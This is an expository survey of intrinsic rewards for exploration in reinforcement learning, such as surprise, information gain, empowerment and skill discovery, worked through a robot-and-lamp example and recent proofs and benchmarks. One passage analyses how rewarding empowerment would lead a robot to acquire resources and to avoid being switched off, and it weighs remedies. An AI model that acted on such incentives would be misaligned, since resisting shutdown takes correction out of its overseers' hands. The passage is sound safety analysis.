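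Even with perfect estimates, a more basic problem would remain, because information gain doesn't measure how useful the information is. Suppose someone hangs a thousand tags on the wall of the robot's room, each hiding a 0 or a 1 that never changes. The robot can learn each digit by turning over the tag, so the tags are worth 1,000 bits of information gain in total, while the lamp and the box are still worth only 2. If turning over a tag takes one step, the robot has no reason to try the switch before the tags. If each tag instead carries a ten-digit number, worth about 33 bits, the robot has good reason to leave the switch until last. Unlike a robot stuck at a noisy TV, it learns something new at each step, but almost none of it would help with anything its owner later asked for.

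Csaky (2026), in *Artificial Agency Program*, proposes subtracting penalties for observing, acting, computing and remembering from the reward for learning progress. This would discourage the robot from using a lot of energy on a small discovery, but it would do little to stop the robot from reading tags, which takes little effort. Csaky also conjectures that, over a wide range of tasks, actions that improve an agent's predictions will also improve its control over things that matter to those tasks. Csaky presents this as a hypothesis to test and accepts that there will be exceptions, such as things that are easy to predict but impossible to control. The tags are also an exception, because reading them gives the robot no control over anything else in the room, whereas trying the switch once lets it turn the lamp on and off whenever it needs to.

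## Control over outcomes as a reward

Once the robot knows the lamp's wiring, it can have light or darkness whenever it likes, while a thousand tags give it nothing to do. A designer could reward this kind of control directly, by measuring how far the robot's choice of action determines what it senses afterwards. Alexander Klyubin and two colleagues proposed such a measure in 2005 and called it empowerment. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, describe it as the most information that an agent could send from its motors to its sensors by way of the environment:

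empowerment(s) = max over p(a₁, …, aₙ) of I(a₁, …, aₙ; o | s)

Here s is the agent's situation, a₁ to aₙ are its next n actions, and o is what it observes after the last of them. The mutual information I(a; o) = H(o) − H(o | a) is how much knowing the actions reduces uncertainty about the observation. The maximum is taken over all probability distributions for choosing the actions. Without it, a robot that always did the same thing would score zero, however many alternatives it had. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) point out in *Empowerment* that the agent only calculates how it could affect the world and doesn't have to carry out the actions.

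### Control in the room

With n = 1, we can measure the robot's control over each object separately. The switch has two positions with different results, so if the robot picks each half the time, its choice accounts for 1 bit of what it sees. The robot can only watch the screen, so knowing its action doesn't reduce the 2 bits of uncertainty about the pattern, and its control is 2 − 2 = 0 bits. The box gives the robot 1 bit of control if it holds a bell and 0 if it doesn't, because an empty box is silent whatever the robot does. A tag gives the robot 0 bits because reading the tag is the only possible action.

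These figures use the true wiring and the true contents of the box. A robot that doesn't know them has to use its own model, which at first predicts a 50% chance of light for either position of the switch, so under that model the robot has no control over the lamp. For the unopened box, the model predicts silence if the robot leaves it still and a 50% chance of ringing if the robot shakes it, which gives 0.32 bits of control.

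| | Surprise, first try | Surprise, later tries | Control, by the robot's model before the first try | True control, at every visit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lamp | 1 bit | 0 | 0 | 1 bit |
| Screen | 2 bits | 2 bits | 0 | 0 |
| Box with a bell | 1 bit | 0 | 0.32 bits | 1 bit |
| Box without a bell | 1 bit | 0 | 0.32 bits | 0 |
| Tag | 1 bit | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Rewarding control excludes both the screen and the tags, which no reward in the previous section did. Even a screen with a button that brings up a new random pattern is worth only 0.56 bits, because the robot can make the pattern change but can't choose the next one. Surprise has no term for the robot's influence, so it doesn't capture this distinction.

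But the robot keeps earning reward for the lamp as long as it stays at the switch. After a hundred steps it has earned 100 bits, even if it set the switch to the same position every time. Once the robot knows the wiring, the box can offer at most the same reward as the lamp, so the robot has no reason to find out whether there is a bell. Because empowerment rewards having control, a robot that already has some can stop exploring.

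Measuring control over the whole room at once doesn't help, because every policy earns the same total reward. With a bell in the room, the robot's five possible actions have five results that it can tell apart (any of the four patterns shows that it went to the screen), so its empowerment is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. Without a bell, it is 2 bits. In either case, the robot can go to any object at any step, so its empowerment stays the same whatever it does.

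Empowerment is more useful where an action now affects how much the agent can do later. Klyubin and colleagues tested it on a simulated cart with a pole hinged to the top. The agent can push the cart left or right, and they calculated how much control ten pushes could give it over the pole's final angle. If the pole leans too far, no sequence of pushes makes any difference and empowerment is zero. When the agent chose the push that led to higher empowerment at each step, it balanced the pole, though nobody had given it that task. Empowerment was slightly higher, by 0.07 bits, when the pole was leaning but swinging back towards upright, but the agent could not reach those states and stay in them.

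### Why control is hard to measure through a camera

The pole has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sequences of ten pushes, few enough to simulate one by one. A body with twelve joints, each of which can move or rest, has 4,096 actions per step and more than 10³⁶ sequences of ten. The standard method, the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, also has to find the best probabilities for those sequences. It starts with a guess and repeatedly gives more weight to sequences whose results stand out from the average result. *Efficient Empowerment* (2015) says this takes too much computation for a robot to run while it acts, because each round requires many samples from a world model. For continuous quantities such as joint angles, *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) notes that no general algorithm exists, only approximations.

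Noise in camera images can also make a robot overestimate its control. Without noise, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different results the agent can produce. Suppose a robot tries sixteen actions once each in front of a noisy television and gets sixteen different images. Counting them gives log₂ 16 = 4 bits of control, when the true figure is zero. To correct this, the robot needs to know how much the image varies when it repeats each action in each situation.

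In 2015 Shakir Mohamed and Danilo Rezende brought a cheaper approach to intrinsic rewards. They train a second model, q, to guess the action from its result, and use the inequality

I(a; o) ≥ H(a) + E[log₂ q(a | o)]

If q predicts perfectly, the last term is zero and the agent has full control. If the results are noise, no model can predict better than chance, and the bound falls to zero or below. If q predicts poorly, the bound underestimates the agent's control, so the agent may neglect effects that are real but hard to detect. Pathak and colleagues used the same kind of inverse model in their curiosity method to choose features, while Mohamed and Rezende use it to compute the reward itself.

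### Skills that an observer can tell apart

Skill discovery replaces the enormous set of action sequences with a short list of learned behaviours. The best-known method is DIAYN, short for "Diversity is All You Need", which Benjamin Eysenbach and colleagues published in 2019. At the start of each episode the program draws a skill number z at random, and the policy acts on the basis of the situation and z. A second network, the discriminator, guesses z from the states the agent visits. The reward at each step is

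log₂ q(z | s) − log₂ p(z)

With two skills and a discriminator that is always right, this reward is 0 − (−1) = 1 bit per step. In the room, the agent could earn it by turning the lamp on under one skill and off under the other. It couldn't earn it by watching the screen under both, because the patterns would look the same. Empowerment is a property of the situation, whatever the agent then does, whereas DIAYN rewards the agent for behaving in distinguishable ways. The number of skills also affects which objects the agent has to use. With two skills it never needs the box, but with five, and a bell in the box, it has to use every object to reach the maximum of 2.32 bits.

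Distinguishable skills may still be useless. A discriminator can separate two skills by a small difference in posture, and once it can do this reliably, more varied behaviour earns no extra reward. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) reviews the field and cites a 2022 proof by Eysenbach and two colleagues that methods of this kind don't learn an optimal skill for every possible reward. The proof also shows that, under an assumption about how the agent adapts, the learned mixture of skills is the best starting point for the least favourable later task. A newer method, METRA, drops mutual information as an objective because its designers found that it doesn't correspond to useful variety in behaviour.

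### Occupying as many paths as possible

Moreno-Bote, Haefner and colleagues (2026), in *How Intrinsic Motivation Underlies Embodied Open-Ended Behavior*, argue for a simpler quantity. Their maximum occupancy principle holds that an agent should keep its future actions and states as varied as possible. It maximises

V = Σ γᵗ · E[H(action at t) + α · H(next state | state and action at t)]

The first entropy term rewards varied actions and the second rewards unpredictable results, with α setting the balance between them. If α is negative, the second term penalises unpredictable results instead, and the formula approximates empowerment.

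In the room, the robot's behaviour depends heavily on α. Suppose the robot knows the wiring and the contents of the box, and its states are its observations. At α = 1 it should make every pairing of an action with a result equally likely. Four of the eight pairs are at the screen, so it spends half its time there. At α = 0 it chooses each of the five actions equally often. At α = −1 it goes to the screen on only about 6% of steps. It doesn't settle at the switch in any of these cases, so it would have tried everything early on. But it gets no extra reward for learning, and it keeps shaking the box even when the box is empty.

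Entropy is more practical than mutual information because the total for a long path is the sum of the totals for its parts, a property that standard planning methods rely on. Moreno-Bote and colleagues show that a simulated four-legged body walks, jumps and turns when it maximizes path entropy, while the same body only runs to the right when rewarded for speed in that direction. They also concede a paradox, the "grand roulette", in which a gambler who finds a wheel with a vast number of possible bets keeps playing forever.

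### A baby and a mobile

Psychologists have known since the 1960s that a young infant will learn to kick if a ribbon ties its foot to a mobile over the crib. Xu and Triesch (2025), in *From Kicking to Causality*, built a reward to reproduce this. Their Causal Action Influence Score compares what the agent sees after a particular action with what it sees in general:

reward = W(p(h | a), p(h))

Here h is a list of visual features and p(h) is their distribution over all of the agent's behaviour. W is the 1-Wasserstein distance, the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where moving probability further takes more work. An action that changes nothing leaves the two distributions equal and earns zero. Unlike empowerment, the score applies to the action just taken and grows with the size of the effect as well as its reliability.

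They tested it on a simulated infant that lay on its back and could move or rest each of twelve joints every 0.6 seconds. For the first 500 steps the mobile hung free. For the next 1,500 an invisible rope tied it to one limb, and for the last 500 the rope was gone. In a second condition, a random force of 40 newtons jostled the mobile throughout. Xu and Triesch compared four rewards:

| Reward | Mobile moves only when pulled | Mobile also jostled at random |
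| --- | --- | --- |
| Distance the mobile travelled | Learned to move the tied limb | Failed |
| Amount of change in the visual features | Learned to move the tied limb | Failed |
| Surprise | Rose when the rope appeared, then faded as the mobile became predictable | Failed |
| Causal Action Influence Score | Learned to move the tied limb | Learned to move the tied limb |

The first two rewards failed because the jostling made them high and erratic whatever the infant did. The influence score worked despite the jostling because random pushes affect both distributions equally. When Xu and Triesch added surprise to the influence score and removed the rope, the infant briefly moved the limb more than before. Real babies do this too, and psychologists call it an extinction burst.

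The experiment supports only the conclusion that comparing outcomes across actions filters out noise that is independent of those actions. It did not test empowerment, learning progress or disagreement between models, some of which might also have worked. The score is also less causal than its name suggests, because the agent estimates p(h | a) from its own behaviour. If it tended to kick whenever something else was about to move the mobile, it would overestimate the effect of its kicks. The baseline also includes the agent's own kicks, so an agent that kicked at every step would make the two distributions identical and receive no reward. Some randomness in the agent's choices prevented that in this experiment.

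### Whether any of this measures agency

Xu and Triesch say that their infant acquires a sense of agency. Some researchers want more from these quantities, namely a test for which systems are agents at all. Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, start from the idea that an agent both influences what it observes and responds to it. They measure both with directed information, a version of mutual information that counts only influence running forwards in time:

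I(A → O) = Σᵢ I(A₁, …, Aᵢ; Oᵢ | O₁, …, Oᵢ₋₁)

Empowerment is the largest value of I(A → O) over a set of possible agents in one environment. Plasticity measures how much an agent's observations can affect its actions. It is the largest value of I(O → A) for one agent over a set of possible environments, so it is zero for a machine that ignores its sensors.

Mathematically, the agent and the environment are both rules that turn a history of signals into the next signal. Swapping their roles shows that an agent's plasticity equals the environment's empowerment over it, and that the agent's empowerment equals the environment's plasticity. When two people play poker, the more one player can influence the other's play, the more the other's play responds. Abel and colleagues also prove that the sum of an agent's empowerment and plasticity over the same stretch of time has an upper limit set by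 the numbers of steps, actions and observations. They illustrate this with a mouse in a corridor of rooms, each with a lever and a light. In the room at one end, the lever does nothing and a coin flip determines the light, so the mouse can only respond to it. In the room at the other end, the lever controls the light completely, so the mouse learns nothing from seeing it change.

Abel and colleagues speculate that a system is an agent if and only if both quantities are above zero. A thermostat would then be an agent, because it responds to the temperature and changes it. If the lamp's wiring is fixed, what the robot sees depends entirely on how it set the switch, so by their definition its plasticity towards the lamp is zero, even if it changes its habits after the first try. They acknowledge that every deterministic environment has this effect, and suggest measuring the influence of observations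 on the agent's memory instead.

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, much the same team (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that a system has agency only relative to a reference frame. They take four conditions from the philosophical literature: an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue that goal. They argue that checking each condition requires a choice that the system itself doesn't settle, and a reference frame is a set of such choices. For instance, a broken thermostat that always sets the heating to 20° fits the goal "set the heating to 20°", and a rock fits the goal of rolling downhill. Calling one goal meaningful and another empty requires a further principle, such as whether the description helps anyone predict the system.

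In the room example, changing only the boundary between the agent and its environment can change the agent's measured control. Suppose the lamp is off, and when the software sends the command to switch it on, the robot's motor carries it out only half the time. The agent's control over the lamp for that step is 0.32 bits if the agent is the software and its actions are commands, but 1 bit if the agent includes the motor and its actions are movements.

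*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that if agency depends on a reference frame, as Abel and colleagues argue, it can't be an objective feature of anything. The objection goes too far, because speed also depends on a frame and physicists measure it without difficulty. But physicists have rules for converting speeds between frames, and Abel and colleagues offer none for agency. They present their argument as purely philosophical and leave a mathematical definition of frames, and a proof, to later work. The dispute matters less to a designer, because choosing the robot's actions and sensors already fixes the boundary between agent and environment, and a reward has to lead to useful behaviour whether or not it also identifies agents.

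### Children, causes and control

The developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik thinks that children gain control as they learn what causes what, and that each process drives the other. Gopnik (2024) presented this idea to philosophers of science in *Empowerment Gain as Causal Learning, Causal Learning as Empowerment Gain*, and Yiu, Allen and colleagues (2025) develop it with her in *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction*. They start from the view that X causes Y if intervening to change X would change Y. High mutual information between actions and outcomes is then a sign of a causal relation that the child can use. They conclude that a more accurate causal model necessarily increases empowerment, and that increasing empowerment leads to a more accurate model.

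Rewarding the gain in control, instead of control itself, would fix the problem with the lamp. According to the robot's model, trying the switch raises its control from 0 bits to 1 bit, and later tries add nothing. Shaking the box either raises its control from 0.32 bits to 1 bit or lowers it to 0, for an average gain of 0.18 bits. If the reward is the sum of these gains across the objects, the robot has a reason to try the switch and shake the box, but not to watch the screen or read the tags.

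The box also shows that "necessarily" is too strong, because a robot that finds it empty has learned a true fact about causes but lowered its estimate of its own control. Klyubin and colleagues give a result that holds on average, which is that knowing any hidden condition can't lower expected empowerment. The converse also has exceptions, since a longer arm would increase a robot's control without teaching it anything. Some knowledge is useful without giving control, as when a robot that can't influence the rain needs to know when rain is likely before it hangs out the washing.

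The evidence from people is suggestive. Yiu and colleagues cite earlier studies in which empowerment described well how adults, and later children, explored online games. One study scored people's choices by whether the objects they made could be used to make more objects. In their own experiment on how children and adults use cues to empowerment when inferring causes and choosing interventions, Yiu and colleagues report that both groups are sensitive to controllability and variability. This fits the proposal, but people can notice how much control they have without being driven to gain more, so it doesn't show that control is what makes children explore. Yiu and colleagues also say that the formal link is still missing, because the standard mathematics of causal learning doesn't describe how a learner's model leads it to choose its next experiment.

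### An agent that profits from its own options

Klyubin and colleagues motivate empowerment by saying that money gives a person more options and high status does the same for a chimpanzee. Rewarding an agent for having options therefore rewards it for acquiring resources, whatever it then does with them. It also rewards the agent for staying switched on. A robot that is off can bring about only one outcome, doing nothing, so its empowerment is log₂ 1 = 0 bits. If a running robot earns 1 bit per step and γ = 0.99, staying on is worth 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 bits, and the robot would gain by spending effort to keep people away from the off switch. Moreno-Bote and colleagues list avoiding such terminal states among the natural features of behaviour under their principle, which is accurate for a model of animals.

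Alexander Turner and colleagues proved in 2021 that optimal policies tend to seek power under a wide range of rewards, so the problem is not limited to empowerment. But an agent with a task seeks power only as far as it helps with the task, whereas empowerment makes power the whole aim. By contrast, the reward for learning in the room runs out after two discoveries, and after that the robot loses no reward if somebody turns it off.

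Keeping n small would stop a robot from saving money, because empowerment over three steps doesn't depend on anything that happens in ten, but it might not stop the robot from avoiding being switched off. The pole-balancing agent looked only eleven steps ahead and had no overall plan, yet it kept the pole up for as long as it ran, because at every step it moved away from states in which it would lose control. A robot with a short horizon could likewise dodge the hand that reaches for its switch every time. And if designers train it to maximise the discounted sum of its empowerment over a lifetime, it will again take the long term into account, even with a small n.

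The other reply is to reward the robot for a person's options instead of its own. Christoph Salge and Daniel Polani suggested in 2017 that this could form part of a replacement for Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. Later systems approximate the person's options, for example by measuring the variety of final states the person could reach. This approach is attractive because the robot can help without working out what the person wants.

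Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that a robot that maximises a person's empowerment can leave that person unable to achieve their goal. In their example, the person has one of four goals and three steps to reach it. The robot can make the goals reachable, or it can block them and let the person flip seven useless switches. With the switches, the person has eight choices at each step (flip one of seven, or none), so there are 8³ = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits of empowerment. With the goals, the person can reach any of the four at any of the three steps, or none, so there are 13 possible histories, or 3.70 bits. The robot therefore chooses the switches. Adding more useless switches widens the gap without limit.

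Mutual information also ignores which action leads to which result, so scrambling the keys on a keyboard leaves the typist with exactly as many bits of influence as before. Maximising one person's empowerment can also reduce other people's. In a 2026 preprint, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues report that an assistant that did this measurably reduced a bystander's empowerment in 27% to 56% of randomly generated environments, depending on the setting.

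They compare empowerment with a measure that Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham proposed in 2026, which they call individual power:

power(s) = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ, summed over the person's possible goals g

C(g) is the chance that the person would achieve g if they pursued it, discounted for delay. The exponent ζ, which is at least 1, sets how much the measure favours near-certain success. When all four goals are certain, the measure is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. With the useless switches, every C(g) is zero and the measure falls to minus infinity, so a robot that maximised it would make the goals reachable. However, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues don't claim that maximising the measure on its own would be safe. The measure requires a list of the goals a person might have and a model of how they would pursue them, and a robot that could influence the list could raise its score by choosing goals that are easy to grant.

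## Testing the rewards by proof and by experiment

Judging a reward outside the small room with the lamp, the screen and the box requires a definition of good exploration that doesn't start from a list of facts to learn. Two studies from late 2026 use different definitions, and their results on surprise conflict. One is a proof in which an agent rewarded for surprise turns down the more informative of two options. The other compares 24 rewards, and plain prediction error does better than several that researchers designed to improve on it.

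### When one policy explores at least as well as another

Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, compare policies by asking whether the experience from one could replace the experience from another. Suppose robots A and B start in identical rooms. A explores at least as well as B if a decoder, a fixed rule for turning one record into another, can use A's record to produce a faithful imitation of what B would have seen. The decoder may use randomness, and A may collect experience for longer than B. But the same decoder must work whatever is in the box and however the lamp is wired, and it does not receive either fact as input.

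By this test, a robot that has set the switch and shaken the box explores at least as well as any other. Its record is enough to determine what every switch setting and every shake would do, and the decoder can generate the screen's patterns by rolling a four-sided die. A robot that has only watched the screen does worse, because a decoder working from its record has to guess whether a shake would produce a ring. The test therefore gives no credit for watching the screen's patterns, and nobody has to label them worthless in advance.

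In symbols, call each way the room might be a world, Q. Let K(π, t) stand for the records that policy π collects in t steps, with their probabilities in each world. The distance between two sets of probabilities u and v is

d(u, v) = ½ Σ |u − v|

which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they never overlap. The error in imitating a target T from a source E, with the best decoder G in the worst world, is

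δ(E, T) = min over G of max over Q of d(G applied to E in Q, T in Q).

Policy π explores at least as well as policy ρ if, for every length n,

δ(K(π, t), K(ρ, n)) → 0 as t grows.

If this holds in only one direction, π strictly dominates ρ. For the robot at the screen, the error in imitating a shake is ½, the same as guessing by coin flip.

If someone uses a record to choose between options with payoffs from 0 to 1, replacing the real record with the imitation lowers the best expected payoff by at most the error, δ. A policy that dominates all the others has therefore collected evidence good enough for any such choice, including choices nobody had thought of while it was exploring.

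### The alarm

Viteri and colleagues then describe a machine with an alarm that either rings once, after an unknown delay, or never rings. At startup, the agent permanently picks one of two modes. In inspection mode, the display immediately shows whether the alarm will ever ring, then goes blank for good. In play mode, the display never shows this but stays on, and each button press brings up a digit that the agent chooses, in a colour decided by a fair coin. After startup, display steps alternate with alarm steps, and in both modes the agent can hear whether the alarm is ringing. The agent initially assigns a probability of ½ to the alarm never ringing, ¼ to it ringing at the first alarm step, ⅛ to it ringing at the second, and so on.

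Inspecting strictly dominates playing. The inspecting agent's record contains the answer and everything the alarm did, and a decoder can generate the digits and colours. The playing agent's record never determines the answer, because a long silence is consistent with both a late alarm and no alarm. The playing agent's error in imitating the inspection is ½, however long it waits. An agent that inspects with probability s has an error of (1 − s)/2.

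Rewarding rare observations leads the agent to play rather than inspect. The nth occurrence of each of the four possible observations earns 1/√n, and an agent with a blank display keeps getting the same observation. By the bounds in the proof, inspecting earns at most about 65 points over 1,000 steps, while pressing the same play button throughout earns at least 85. Over any period of 64 steps or more, no optimal policy includes inspection.

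An agent rewarded for surprise also chooses play. Both modes give 2 bits of surprise at startup. After that, the coin-flip colour in play mode gives 1 bit at every display step, while the blank display in inspection mode gives none. The playing agent also gets more surprise from the alarm, because it knows less about it. At the first alarm step, it can expect 0.81 bits, against 0.5 for the agent that inspected. Making the agent more patient doesn't help, since it prefers play at every discount rate between 0 and 1.

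Empowerment is 1 bit at each display step in play mode, where the agent controls the digit, and 0 at alarm steps or with a blank display. Playing therefore earns half a bit per step on average, and inspecting earns nothing after startup. This choice is easier to defend than the other two because if the agent's owner later wanted a particular digit on the display, the playing agent could show it and the inspecting agent couldn't. Viteri and colleagues' criterion compares only evidence, so keeping control doesn't count.

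The alarm also makes the loss look worse than it would usually be. After ten silent alarm steps, the playing agent gives only about a 0.1% chance that the alarm will still ring, so for most purposes it knows the answer. The error stays at ½ because it is measured in the worst world, and there is always some world in which the alarm rings later than the agent has waited. But the three rewards would still fail if inspection revealed a fact that never came up again. The display would be just as rewarding, and the playing agent would never learn the fact.

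### Four bits at once or three in stages

Some rewards depend directly on how much an observation changes the agent's beliefs. Viteri and colleagues tested four of these, and all four lead the agent to choose inspection in the alarm world under any discount. The four differ in a second example, which has sixteen equally likely worlds, one for each string of four bits. The agent can open with an action that reveals all four bits at once, or with one that reveals three of them, one per step, after which it can't learn the fourth.

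| Reward for a change in belief | Four bits at once | Three bits in stages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Information gain | 4 | 3 |
| Squared change in each probability (Brier) | 0.94 | 0.44 |
| Squared change in the square root of each probability (Hellinger) | 1.50 | 1.76 |
| Absolute change in each probability | 1.88 | 3 |

This happens with absolute change, for example. When the agent learns all four bits together, the probability of the true world rises from 1/16 to 1 and the other fifteen worlds fall by 1/16 each, for a total reward of 15/8. When it learns a single bit, half of the remaining worlds lose a total of ½ and the other half gain ½, for a reward of 1. Learning only three bits, one at a time, therefore earns 3, which is more than the reward for learning all four together.

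Information gain and squared change don't have this flaw. On average, each equals the rise in a score for how concentrated the agent's beliefs are, so the total depends only on where those beliefs start and end. The other two rewards give a higher total when the beliefs take a less direct route. They favour the staged option at every discount rate from 0.9 upwards and with no discounting.

### Which rewards pass

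For a finite number of worlds, Viteri and colleagues prove that total information gain and total squared change in belief both increase whenever exploration strictly improves. The proof requires the agent to start with a nonzero probability for each world, update its beliefs exactly and not discount future rewards. If some policy dominates all the others, the policies that maximize these rewards are exactly those that explore completely. The robot's room has only four worlds, so this agrees with the earlier result that information gain leads to the switch and the box.

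With infinitely many worlds, the guarantee can fail. In the alarm world, every policy gains 2 bits in total over an endless life, because even an agent that plays becomes almost certain about the alarm. Inspecting and playing therefore score equally on total information gain, but inspecting scores higher under any discount or fixed deadline.

The table includes three more rewards, which Viteri and colleagues tested in tiny worlds with one hidden bit.

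| Reward | World | What the best policy does | Error that remains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Visit counts, over 64 steps or more | Alarm | Never inspects | ½ |
| Surprise, discounted | Alarm | Never inspects | ½ |
| Empowerment, discounted or averaged | Alarm | Never inspects | ½ |
| Varied paths (maximum occupancy) | Five states | Reads the bit in a third of runs | ⅓ |
| Varied states | Three states | Never reads the bit | ½ |
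| Distinguishable skills (DIAYN) | Five states | Reads the bit in at most half of runs | ¼ to ½ |
| Absolute or Hellinger change in belief | Four bits | Takes three bits in stages | ½ |
| Information gain or Brier, discounted | Alarm, four bits | Inspects, takes all four bits | 0 |

An agent following the maximum occupancy principle reads the bit in a third of runs. This is because reading leads to one final state, a random alternative leads to either of two others, and the agent makes all three equally likely. With DIAYN, two skills have to end in different states, so only one of them can include reading the bit, and in some optimal pairs neither does.

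Learning progress does worse than information gain. Schmidhuber's later version of it, compression progress, rewards an agent for finding a shorter description of its whole history. Viteri and colleagues give the agent two buttons. One shows a bit that distinguishes two possible worlds, and the other shows the result of a single coin flip. Whichever bit the agent gets then repeats forever. The resulting histories look alike, so a reward computed only from the history can't distinguish the informative button from the coin flip. The paper proves that for any such reward with fixed background knowledge, one of the two ways of assigning the bits to the buttons makes an uninformative policy optimal. The result doesn't apply if the program computing the reward is given the set of possible worlds.

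These results all concern policies that already maximize their reward exactly. They don't show how a neural network would behave while learning from such a reward, or what it would learn in the process. The criterion also has no deadline, so it doesn't help with the thousand tags. A robot that reads every tag before it touches the switch still counts as exploring completely. In some worlds no policy can explore completely, for instance if opening one of two envelopes destroys the other.

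Viteri and colleagues also define a score by adding up the errors in imitating a long list of other policies. The score rises with every strict improvement in any set of worlds, but they prove that no algorithm can compute it for every policy. They tried simplified versions on 22 small problems with three steps each. On a test of imitating four-step records, the version that minimizes the average error did better than the Brier reward on 18 of the 22 problems. In an earlier trial with a different measure, another version did better than Brier in none of ten comparisons and worse in five. So far the criterion is more useful for finding faults in rewards than for training a robot.

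### Twenty-four rewards in one learner

In *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*, Keller, Kutscher and colleagues (2026) judge exploration by how well the agent can do a task afterwards. They built 24 intrinsic rewards into DreamerV3, the version of Dreamer that found diamonds in Minecraft by playing. Nine reward prediction error, uncertainty or learning progress, four reward visits to rarely seen states, and eleven reward control or distinguishable skills. Each reward can affect the world model only through the data the agent collects.

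They also varied how the world model learns its internal features. One version reconstructs each observation, another predicts the features of the next observation, and a third matches its internal state to the features of the current observation while keeping those features from duplicating each other.

The first test covered 25 tasks with simulated bodies, and the agent received readings from the joints rather than a camera. It explored for a million steps with an intrinsic reward. A separate policy for the task then trained only inside the world model, using predictions of the task's reward that had not influenced the exploration. With many of the intrinsic rewards, this policy performed as well as an agent trained on the task itself.

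The second test used Craftax Classic, a game where the player gathers materials and makes tools, and where some achievements depend on earlier ones. The agents saw images and explored for five million steps. The best result was 51% of the task-trained agent's score. Plain prediction error did well, but many of the rewards for rare states, control or skills did no better than random actions. Reconstructing observations generally produced the best world models, although the rewards for control and skills worked better without it.

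The poor results for control are weak evidence against empowerment itself. Several of the versions are one-step approximations, and two of them don't search for the action probabilities that give the most control, even though the definition requires it. Keller and colleagues suspect that the main difficulty is estimating mutual information from images.

They also tested how quickly an agent learns a task once it can practise. The agent kept its world model and stored data but started with a new policy. In the table, a gain of 100 would equal the full score of a task-trained agent, and zero means that exploring beforehand was no better or worse than learning from scratch. The figures are averages over nine settings, which pair Craftax and two versions of a walking task with each of the three kinds of world model.

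| Reward during exploration | Average gain |
| --- | --- |
| Prediction error on the world model's own features | 17.7 |
| Prediction error on inverse-model features | 12.8 |
| Disagreement between models | 19.8 |
| Conditional information gain | 10.7 |
| Random network distillation | 20.1 |
| Never Give Up | 23.8 |

The rewards in the second and fourth rows are refinements, but they did worse than the simpler rewards above them. Conditional information gain corrects for counting the same discovery twice, but that correction brought no benefit here. The implementations also differ in their settings, so the gaps may not come from the formulas alone.

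Never Give Up, a method from 2020, multiplies two kinds of novelty: how different a state is from recent ones, and how unfamiliar it is over the agent's whole life. It gave the largest benefit in Craftax. An agent that had already explored for five million steps scored 15.8 after 500,000 steps of practice. An agent that started from scratch scored 5.9 after the same amount of practice, and needed about 3.1 million steps to match the first agent's score. Including exploration, the first agent used more steps in total, so the method saves steps only if the same exploration serves several tasks.

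In a simulated kitchen, a robot arm explored for a million steps with a kettle, a microwave, a light switch, two cabinets and a burner. With random network distillation, it succeeded at the microwave task every time. None of the 24 rewards led to success with the hinged cabinet, and only one led to any success with the burner, with a success rate of 20%.

More practice inside the world model did not always help. Keller and colleagues trained the task policy there for 5,000, 50,000 or 500,000 rounds before it acted. On the walking task from images, each increase improved both the first attempts and the later learning. In Craftax, 50,000 rounds improved the first attempts but made the agent worse at learning from real practice afterwards. With 500,000 rounds, the later learning suffered considerably more and the first attempts no longer improved. They attribute this to the model, which simulates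 familiar situations well but misses the steps that lead further, so the policy becomes committed to what the model covers. However, the 500,000-round policy also trained during the exploration rather than after it, so the number of rounds may not be the only cause of its results.

### Ice, lava and moving walls

*From Curiosity to Competence* (Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu, 2025) tests how different rewards affect an agent's behavior around danger, which neither the alarm nor Craftax was built to show. The agents move through a grid with lava, which ends the episode, and slippery ice, where a move may not take the agent where it intended to go. A simple agent, which kept a table of every position, explored for 10,000 steps, in five runs per reward.

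The agent rewarded for information gain discovered the most positions but died often, because learning how often the ice sends a move in each direction takes many tries, and the ice lies next to lava. The agent rewarded for empowerment stayed where it started and never died. When Mantiuk and colleagues added the two rewards together, the agent explored most of the grid and made more discoveries per death than with either reward alone. Every death in these runs led to a restart. A real robot might not get a restart, so entering the lava would be permanent, much like the choice at startup in the alarm world.

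They then ran a Dreamer agent that learned its own features from images. In worlds that behaved predictably, novelty and information gain prepared it best for later tasks. In worlds where walls or balls moved at random, empowerment did better, and it kept the agent moving instead of staying in a comfortable spot. The sum or product of information gain and empowerment generally matched or beat either one alone, though the advantage was smaller than in the simple grid. Unexpectedly, the agent could earn novelty without going anywhere, because the world model's features kept shifting as it learned, which made familiar places look new.

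The agent rewarded for information gain kept watching the randomly moving walls. This does not contradict the proof, because Viteri and colleagues' version of the reward counts only what the agent learns about how the world works. The Dreamer version also counts what each image reveals about the current state, including where the walls are, which brings back the noisy TV problem.

Zhou's slides *Merits of curiosity* (2024) describe a simulation study by Lucas Gruaz and two colleagues. A main result was that the performance of each intrinsic reward depended strongly on the structure of the environment. Agents that sought both novelty and information gain always came close to the best performance.

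### Why surprise fails the proof and does well in the benchmark

For an agent with exact beliefs, expected surprise equals the information gain plus the randomness that learning cannot remove. The two rewards are therefore equal in an environment without randomness. If the robot's room has no screen, a robot rewarded for surprise sets the switch once and shakes the box once, after which it can earn no more reward.

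The simulated bodies are close to that case, because the same push from the same posture always has the same result. Prediction error there mostly reflects what the world model has not yet learned. Craftax has some randomness, but nothing like a television that the agent can switch to a new channel at any time. Keller and colleagues also measure the error on the world model's internal features instead of on pixels, which may remove some of the remaining noise. The alarm world, by contrast, has a display that produces a random bit every second step, indefinitely.

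The benchmark also has no permanent choices. Its agents start again after each episode, so an agent that wastes one episode can try something else in the next. In the alarm world, an agent that makes a single wrong choice at startup can never get the answer.

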